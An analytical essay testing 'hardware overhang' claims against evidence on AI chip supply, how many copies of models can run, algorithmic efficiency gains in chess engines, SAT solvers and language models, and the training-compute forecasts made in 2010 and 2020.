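In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. From this and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 7 million digital workers. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, mostly because nobody knows how many GPT-5 tokens equal an hour of human work. Older forecasts commonly divided the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute. That method would have given only about 100,000 workers.

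These digital workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, and they were few compared with the world's workforce. But the leading laboratories together employed only about 10,000 people, so each employee would have had about 700 digital workers. That is close to Forethought's assumption of AI labour equal to 900 researchers for each human researcher. However, OpenAI would have had to cut off its customers to use all its digital workers for research, because it was using the same chips to answer about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day.

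Running a model once costs almost nothing compared with training it, but customers use models so much that the total costs of training and use are similar. OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models.

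### Chips from 2012 to 2026

AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. GPT-3, in 2020, took about 600,000 times as much. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

Falling chip prices explain only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. In the late-software scenario, hardware gets cheaper for years while people wait for a program that can use it. Language model developers instead raised their spending much faster than prices fell, because each larger training run already gave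 them a better model.

There was some slack at the start. At the speed Andy Jones assumed for Nvidia's V100 chips, training GPT-3 in 30 days would have taken about 4,000 of them. They would have cost about $40 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each investing around $20 billion a year.

Spare hardware disappeared after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and buyers still could not get all the chips they wanted. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a large stock of suitable chips had been idle in 2022, buyers could have rented those instead of waiting for new ones.

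The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips suit the work better. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a year's growth at 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for compute. Demand seems to have grown faster still. Google's token traffic and an estimate for all providers had both risen about tenfold in a year by May, when Epoch AI compared them with supply. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Most of those were probably input, but the output still came to about a million tokens per employee per day, four times what a person thinks in a working day by the measure above.

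Rental prices are the best evidence of whether hardware was spare. Owners of idle chips would have cut prices to attract customers, but the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at busy times. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had been using for its own models.

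If all that money were for the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed $1.50 to $3.00 when they estimated what developers had spent on training in 2024 and 2025. The real price is lower than $5.70 because the money also covers a share of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

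Memory chips ran short in 2026 too. The shortage probably limits how many copies of a model can run even more than it limits training, because processors generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

Some evidence suggests that there was spare hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have handled every token then being processed in the world, even with a trillion-parameter model, as long as the inputs were not too long. Those chips made up only about 40% of AI computing power. The five leading laboratories also used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though much of the rest was used to run other companies' models or to select the posts and advertisements people see.

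Hardware already in use can count as an overhang, because AI Impacts' definition requires only that people could divert it to powerful AI once the software exists. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that they can. But diversion would have provided far less than the ten-thousand-fold increase in computing power that the AI got in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute, so renting every other AI chip on Earth would have given them five to seven times as much as they had.

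### Two forecasts from 2010

Sandberg's summary of the 2010 talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, contains two forecasts that can be checked against what happened, at least for strong systems short of human level. If hardware was the main obstacle, the first system would be "pretty close to the limits of what researchers can afford". If software was the main obstacle, many copies would run immediately.

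The two were alternatives because Sandberg considered only the cost of running an AI. Most of the cost of a neural network comes from training it, before anyone can use it. A developer can therefore spend all it can afford on training and still have enough hardware to run thousands of copies.

The forecast about affordability was right about laboratories' total budgets but wrong about individual models. By June 2026, investment by five large technology companies that build much of this hardware was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But a single training run uses a small share of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The shares at two much smaller Chinese developers,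 Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%.

Most of the remainder went to experiments, to generating training data, and to models the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and costly run.

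Anthropic's models were further from the limit of its hardware than outsiders had thought. Most of those it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a quarter of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four days. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. But even a run three times as large would have needed all of the chips for less than two weeks.

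The calculation for GPT-3 probably understates how many copies a laboratory can run, because it counts only the machines that trained the model. The laboratory could also run copies on its other research machines, though it would have to stop its experiments.

The forecast that developers could run many copies was more accurate. Capable models were never rare, and they were cheap from the start. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour-long debugging task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. A developer that can run only a few copies of its system can't sell the system's work to hundreds of millions of people at a tenth of the human price.

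But the number of copies grew very fast because OpenAI kept renting more chips, not because it had a stock of spare hardware. Many of those chips did not exist when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power every year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

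Predicting in 2010 that people would copy a useful program took no special insight. Gwern deserves more credit for explaining in a comment why whoever trains a neural network necessarily has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it, which has held for every large language model since. But this reasoning followed from how neural networks work and didn't depend on software being late.

### A surplus could still appear

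Despite the shortage of 2026, there could still be a large hardware surplus when human-level systems arrive. Chips are scarce at current prices, but most are used for work worth less than a skilled person's time. The owner of a system that could replace an engineer could outbid many of today's users, much as Anthropic took over Colossus 1.

*Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who expected it would be possible to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 at once and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought there might be 100 million human-equivalents when human-level AI arrives, and that they would soon think more than ten times as fast as people. Davidson's number for GPT-5 is close to the later estimate of 7 million workers, but this is only weak support for his forecast because the estimate's range is wide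 enough to fit almost any forecast.

The most specific forecast, in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, is that by the end of 2027 one leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6% of its compute. Those AIs would generate about 660 million tokens a second, so all of the company's compute could generate about 11 billion. In September 2025, OpenAI could have generated about 500 million a second by running GPT-5 on all its chips. Reaching 11 billion would therefore take a 22-fold increase in a little over two years, which a company would achieve if it kept quadrupling its compute every year.

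So the number of tokens only continues the trend. It is less clear whether a superintelligent system could run on as little compute per token as GPT-5. AI 2027 predicts that better algorithms will make this possible, and the compute needed for a given result has been falling quickly. But the first system to reach a new level of ability may do so by reasoning about each problem for a very long time. In that case, a laboratory might have a few copies that match the best human experts and millions that do more ordinary work, until it found a way to get the same results with less compute.

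New hardware would not help much at first, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A sudden surplus would have to come from chips already in service, and the leading laboratories are taking a growing share of those. Epoch AI calculated that if the top two laboratories had 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years, which would leave little for them to divert.

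This reverses part of the 2010 argument, in which every year of delay makes the overhang larger. If human-level AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2027, its builders will probably be able to run far more copies, but mostly on machines they will already be using for weaker models.

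## How much more better algorithms get from the same machines

The old-hardware claim is that better software can get more work out of machines that are already busy. Chess is a good first test, because chess programs have had ratings on a common scale for decades.

### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its algorithms were simple by the standards of 2020. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke worked out how small a computer could have done the same job with a modern program.

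The program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. hippke simulated 10,000 games in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. hippke set Stockfish's speed by limiting the number of positions it could examine per game. Old benchmark results linked each speed to a processor's MIPS (millions of instructions a second), and each processor to the year it went on sale.

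Strength was measured by Elo rating, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points in their games. On a fast PC of 2019, at around 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. On a machine running at 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

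hippke also plotted the leading programs of each period on the computers of their time. At its widest, the gap between them and Stockfish 8 was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

The measurement errors are too small to change this. hippke estimated the error in compute at about 20%, and certainly below 50%. The dates could be off by up to two years. The slowed-down Stockfish kept a modern amount of memory, but hippke later found that memory makes very little difference to its strength. Games between versions of one program exaggerate the differences between them, so the method may even underrate Stockfish on slow machines.

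A bigger problem is that nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994. Its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes a lot of modern computing power. So part of the apparent hardware saving comes from work that faster machines did beforehand.

### Why very slow machines gain less

The gap narrows on machines as old as the 386, the generation before the 486. According to hippke, this is because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

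The same improvement in an algorithm can be worth far more on a faster machine. Suppose that to look one move further ahead, an old program must examine four times as many positions, and a new program only twice as many because it ignores bad moves. On a machine that can examine 32 positions, the new program looks five moves ahead. The old program would need to examine 1,024 positions to look that far, or 32 times as many. On a machine that can examine 1,024 positions, the new program looks ten moves ahead, and the old one would need about a million positions, or about 1,000 times as many.

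Engines that rely on large neural networks lose more strength on slow computers than Stockfish 8 does. They do a lot of arithmetic for each position, which suits graphics processors but is slow on old processors, and a large network may not fit into an old computer's memory. hippke estimated that one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, would play at about 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 needed about half as much compute to play equally well.

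A factor of two is small next to a gap of 100 or 1,000, and a program rated 3,000 Elo would still have beaten Kasparov. But the estimate covers only the computation needed to play, and no computer of the 1990s could have trained the network. hippke also warned that human-level AI might need hardware that older machines lack, just as Leela needs graphics processors. The overhang would then be smaller until factories had made enough of the new hardware.

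### Old engines on new computers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked about the reverse case, an old program on a modern computer. hippke tried it in July 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, using Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had been among the strongest since 1980. Fritz, a leading program of 1997, was the obvious choice, but versions from before 2001 can't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel played 1,000 games against a current Stockfish overnight and lost them all. A rating needs at least a few draws, so the result couldn't show how much extra compute Rebel would have needed.

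A comparison over a shorter period worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, good processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times as fast. So software improved about 1.5-fold a year and hardware about 1.3-fold. Giving the old program the faster processor closed 30% to 50% of the ratings gap, depending on which rating list hippke used. Better algorithms accounted for the remaining 50% to 70%. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

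From version 12 on, Stockfish evaluated positions with a small neural network designed to run well on ordinary processors, which shows that neural networks don't always need special hardware.

### The same test on logic problems

Chess might be unusual, so a test on another problem is useful. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a program must make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false, or prove that this is impossible. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

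Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
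| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New software on the old computer slightly beat old software on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. They left out solvers that use several processor cores at once, so they probably understated hardware's contribution.

The table also shows that better software helped more on faster hardware. Replacing the best old solver with the best new one solves 33 more problems on the 1999 computer and 102 more on the 2019 computer. MapleSat was the best solver on the new machine, but on the old one it did barely better than Grasp, which was 23 years older. Counts of solved problems don't convert neatly into compute, since they depend on how hard the problems are. Still, the pattern is the same as in chess, where better algorithms improved results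 on old machines but improved them more on fast ones.

### Forecasts from 2020 and 2021

hippke predicted from the chess result that future AI algorithms in general would probably get two to three orders of magnitude more out of the hardware of 2020. hippke gave no date and wanted to see the experiment repeated on problems such as speech and image recognition. For chess, hippke expected diminishing returns and guessed that the gap would stay below three orders of magnitude.

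A 2021 forum post, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, made a bolder version of the claim in five predictions.

1. The neural networks of the time, including GPT, learn so inefficiently from data that they will never outperform the human brain in every field, however large they become. Robotics doesn't count.
2. The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that gains much more from extra data.
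3. A handful of scientific papers could describe that algorithm.
4. Once the mathematics is public, people will be running it at scale on ordinary chips in less than ten years.
5. Within another ten years, a start-up will be able to afford a version that surpasses the smartest person alive.

Commenters objected to the title because the post describes hardware that is ahead of algorithms, and the writer agreed. When asked how confident they were in the predictions, the writer said at least 10%. One commenter gave the first prediction a 95% chance but the fourth far less than 5%, arguing that brains have many more connections than chips. In a sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, the writer was more than 50% confident that off-the-shelf hardware would be enough for a start-up to build a superintelligence.

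The last two predictions can't be scored, because nobody has published the brain's learning algorithm and the ten years have not begun. The first is hard to refute, since it holds as long as people stay ahead in a single field. But the reasoning behind the predictions has held up badly. The sequel argued that more hardware for existing algorithms would not reach human level and that a major theoretical insight was missing. By 2026, descendants of GPT could do weeks of human work under guidance, and their developers had built them by improving the same kind of network and giving it far more compute.

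hippke's forecast is easier to test, because researchers have measured how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls.

### How fast AI software has improved

In 2020, three months before hippke's post, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated how far the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had fallen. The drop was 44-fold by 2019, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the rate as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. This trend is the fairest baseline for hippke's forecast because anyone could have extended it at the time. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would come in 2029 and a thousandfold gain at the end of 2033.

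Language models improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and got about sixfold a year. They started from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on one scale of capability. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

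capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without better software, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, to gain as much.

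The result depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra compute helps. If extra compute helps less, better software must explain more of the progress. Meta's Llama 2 models alone would give a software improvement of a factor of 4 a year, and its Llama 3.1 models alone would give a factor of 20. Across all the models, the plausible range was from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

At sixfold a year, a hundredfold gain takes ln(100)/ln(6), or about 2.6 years, and a thousandfold gain takes about 3.9 years. Progress at that rate from August 2020 would have reached the low end of hippke's range in early 2023 and the high end in mid-2024.

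| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to 100-fold | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024, language models | 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues in 2025, language models | 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Even at threefold a year, the gain would have passed a hundredfold in late 2024 and would reach a thousandfold around the end of 2026. So hippke was probably right about the direction and the size, at least for the largest models. But hippke gave no date, and the forecast would eventually come true at any of these rates, so hippke gets little credit for beating the trend.

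Some estimates are higher still. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the post objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency.

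All these estimates use public guesses about training compute, and Anthropic's figures suggest that some were wrong. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. If a model took less compute than outsiders thought, its software must be better than they thought. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used for Grok 4 in 2025. xAI could have trained those models on the machines it already had if it had used Anthropic's methods.

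A comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, covers a longer period. The two took about the same compute to train, but Epoch AI reports that the newer one does much better on a broad test of exam questions. Epoch estimates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold gain each year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and 3,000-fold, a range that easily includes hippke's.

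This doesn't quite mean that somebody could have built gpt-oss-20b in 2020. Developers often train small models on text that larger models wrote, and the total training compute usually leaves out the larger model's share. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT already existed. Old machines can run such models or repeat the last stage of their training, but the work that made them possible needs newer machines, as was also true of Leela Chess Zero.

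hippke's experiment measured the cost of playing chess, so its closest equivalent is the cost of running a language model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on hard science questions 3.2-fold a year, in models that anyone can download. Cheaper hardware contributed only about 1.3-fold. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes just under four years.

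### Gains that need large machines

Ho and colleagues assumed that an improvement gives the same gain at every scale, and said they didn't have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by experiment.

Researchers first took small models and removed modern improvements, such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order, one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but together the improvements reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9, because some of them do the same job. The total rose to about 76 after the researchers added estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had found a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

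Most of the missing gain appeared in larger models. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time. Transformers, which compare all the tokens with one another, replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the change from LSTMs to early transformers.

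Another factor of 3.7 came from correcting a mistake many developers made until 2022, which was to train models that were too large on too little text. A later rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, on a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. That model would have been better and cost less than a third as much to run. This is one of the clearest examples of the old-hardware claim, because the improvement needed neither new chips nor a new kind of network.

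All the remaining improvements together multiplied the gain by 2.6, bringing it to about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total gain came from the two changes that matter more in larger models.

Better algorithms have helped small machines far less than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that hardware gains in ten years under Moore's law. A computer that performs a billion operations a second, roughly a home PC from around 2000, would take four months to perform that many operations.

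By contrast, the large cluster that trained GPT-3 had more than enough compute to get the full benefit of a transformer, and OpenAI was already using one. It could still gain from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and from the smaller improvements. In this accounting, those gains come to less than tenfold by 2023, far short of hippke's hundredfold. The rest would have to come from things Gundlach and colleagues did not measure, such as better training data and the extra training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

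In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained every combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they increased efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. At this scale, hippke's hundredfold gain would therefore take ten years.

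These results fit hippke's expectation that small machines gain less. But Patel and Han point out that data might have a weaker effect in large models, which can learn from mediocre text without much harm. They also argue that better designs mainly made enormous training runs possible, by keeping them from breaking down. That benefit doesn't show up in a comparison at fixed compute, and it doesn't help anyone whose machines can't do an enormous run.

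The finding on scale warrants caution. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rest on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic, and notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. That is hard to explain if most software gains need more compute.

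Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small over short periods. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tried the new methods on the old budget, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. But over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, training budgets grew several million-fold at the rate they cite, and most of the measured gain could come from that growth.

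This also matters for the late-software claim, in which AI researchers improve the software while the hardware stays fixed. If Davidson's argument is right, recent rates of progress need only a modest reduction to apply to that scenario, while rates measured over the whole period since 2012 would need a large one.

### Steady progress or sudden steps

An overhang in hippke's sense could be used up gradually or all at once. A yearly rate of algorithmic improvement suggests that this happens gradually, but the rate is an average and can include sudden jumps.

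The transformer was the largest algorithmic improvement in language models. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over LSTMs at about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, and other estimates range from 20 to 60. This is the clearest support for the idea that a single insight can get much more out of existing machines, but even the highest estimate is below the hundredfold minimum in hippke's forecast.

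The gain from transformers also didn't look like a jump, partly because it grew as training runs did. A series of ever larger transformers of the same design seems to become steadily more efficient when measured against an LSTM, by about 63% a year in one of the paper's examples. It shows no progress against an ordinary transformer, because the design hasn't changed. Some of the smooth curves that forecasters extend may therefore be the result of one old discovery and a great deal of spending on larger training runs.

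SAT solvers improved in a similar way. In the late 1990s they began recording why a line of search had failed so as not to repeat it. The old solvers in the comparison by Fichte and colleagues already used this method, so the gains in the table came from the long series of refinements that the paper describes. Without another breakthrough, gradual work can still add up to as much as twenty years of hardware progress.

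Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best language models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of notes, nostalgebraist argued that the change in 2024 was really a change at OpenAI. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models similarly doubled in late 2025. One explanation is that both companies began training models to reason, about a year apart. If so, coding agents may deserve less credit for Anthropic's recent speed-up than people have given them.

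The sharpest break so far is in figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on how well 13 of its models predict text from OpenAI's own code, before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so nine months brought as much improvement as five years at the earlier pace. A sudden release of an overhang might produce this pattern, but so might a much larger training run or a better collection of code, and the error figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

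## The 2020 forecast of training runs a hundred times larger

The spending claim is easier to test than the other four because a company with enough money can decide to train a larger model but can't schedule the discovery of a better algorithm. The best-known version of the claim is Andy Jones's post of 27 July 2020, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, with "timelines measured in months".

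The forecast was unusual at the time. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 for GPT-3's second anniversary, recalls that the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention when OpenAI posted it in May 2020. Many readers thought it absurd to train a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. Jones, by contrast, thought GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and expected large companies to notice.

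### What a hundredfold increase would cost

Jones measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP a second, and training GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

For the upper price, Jones assumed Nvidia's V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion FLOP a second. A petaflop/s takes 33 of these chips, which cost about $330,000. Spread over a year, that is roughly $900 a day, which Jones rounded up to $1,000. Jones based the lower price on a $1,000 gaming card that could reach 125 trillion FLOP a second on the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. Eight cards make a petaflop/s for about $22 a day, which Jones rounded up to $25. Jones doubted that anyone could reach that price in practice, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

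| Size of run | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones used an outside estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute and guessed that labour had cost another $10 million. A hundred times the compute would cost $500 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so Jones thought it entirely plausible that one of them would spend $1 billion or more on a larger GPT. Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology further from making money.

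Some of the post's arithmetic is loose. It also puts the cost of a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 at $1 billion, which would require a price of about $275 per petaflop/s-day. The post leaves out the rest of the research, which Epoch AI found takes more compute than the final run. If the final run were a tenth of the total, as it was at OpenAI in 2024, a $500 million run would be part of a $5 billion research programme, an eighth of what Google was spending each year on research and equipment together. Google could have afforded that, but its most senior executives would have had to decide that they wanted it.

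### Unspent money and unbuilt chips

Jones estimated that training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 V100s running for a year, and that these chips were worth $5 million, or about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A run 100 times larger would need 50,000 chips for a year, equal to one quarter's sales. Finishing it in three months would take 200,000 chips, equal to a year's sales. Jones recognised that several companies scaling up at once could exhaust the supply, and that Nvidia could hardly expand production within months.

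The 1% was probably too high, since $5 million is about 0.4% of the $1.14 billion in data-centre sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in April 2020. With this correction, one year-long run would take a little under half of a quarter's sales. Jones also left out the AI chips that Google designed for itself (TPUs).

Even with these adjustments, Jones had mostly found unspent money. A company following the plan would have had to order chips that Nvidia had not made yet. The AI Impacts definition requires that the hardware already exist when the obstacle disappears, so this was at best a partial overhang.

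### The obstacles Jones considered

Jones discussed seven things besides money that might hold back larger runs.

The most serious doubt about the forecast was that scaling might stop working. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improve predictably with more compute, but they expected the pattern to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Jones guessed that the short passages used in the experiments might explain this. One reader thought GPT-3 was already close to the limit. Another replied that the estimate was so vague that the breakdown could come anywhere between 10,000 and a million petaflop/s-days.

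GPT-3 could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and doubling the length of a passage quadruples the computation needed to compare all its tokens with one another. Jones was less worried about the amount of text available for training. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that.

Connecting the chips was another problem, because a developer that knows how to make 500 of them work together may not know how to do it with 500,000. The supply of chips was a separate obstacle.

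The last two were commercial. One was that nothing like a patent protects a trained model, so competition might drive profits towards zero. Jones doubted this would deter anyone while there were so many human jobs to automate. The other was that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 might cost $2 a page to run, when GPT-3 wrote about 500 pages for a dollar. Jones thought $2 was still very cheap.

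Jones wrote that three of the seven possible obstacles (long passages, networking and chip supply) might take longer than months to solve. If even one of these had turned out to be a real obstacle, the forecast would have been too early however much money the companies spent. Jones still put "months" in the forecast, despite having listed good reasons to doubt the dates.

### The runs that followed

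Training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model and developer | Made public | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
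| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 |
| Gemini Ultra, Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 |
| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 2026 | 9 × 10^26 | 2,900 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Meta published its own, and the sizes of Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and PaLM are public. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's compute, and the usual estimate relies on leaked details. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's performance, and the estimate for Gemini Ultra depends partly on such an inference. The last row comes from Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026), which cites a *New York Times* calculation that GPT-6 Astra took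 nearly 10^27 operations, about 50 million times as many as the first GPT.

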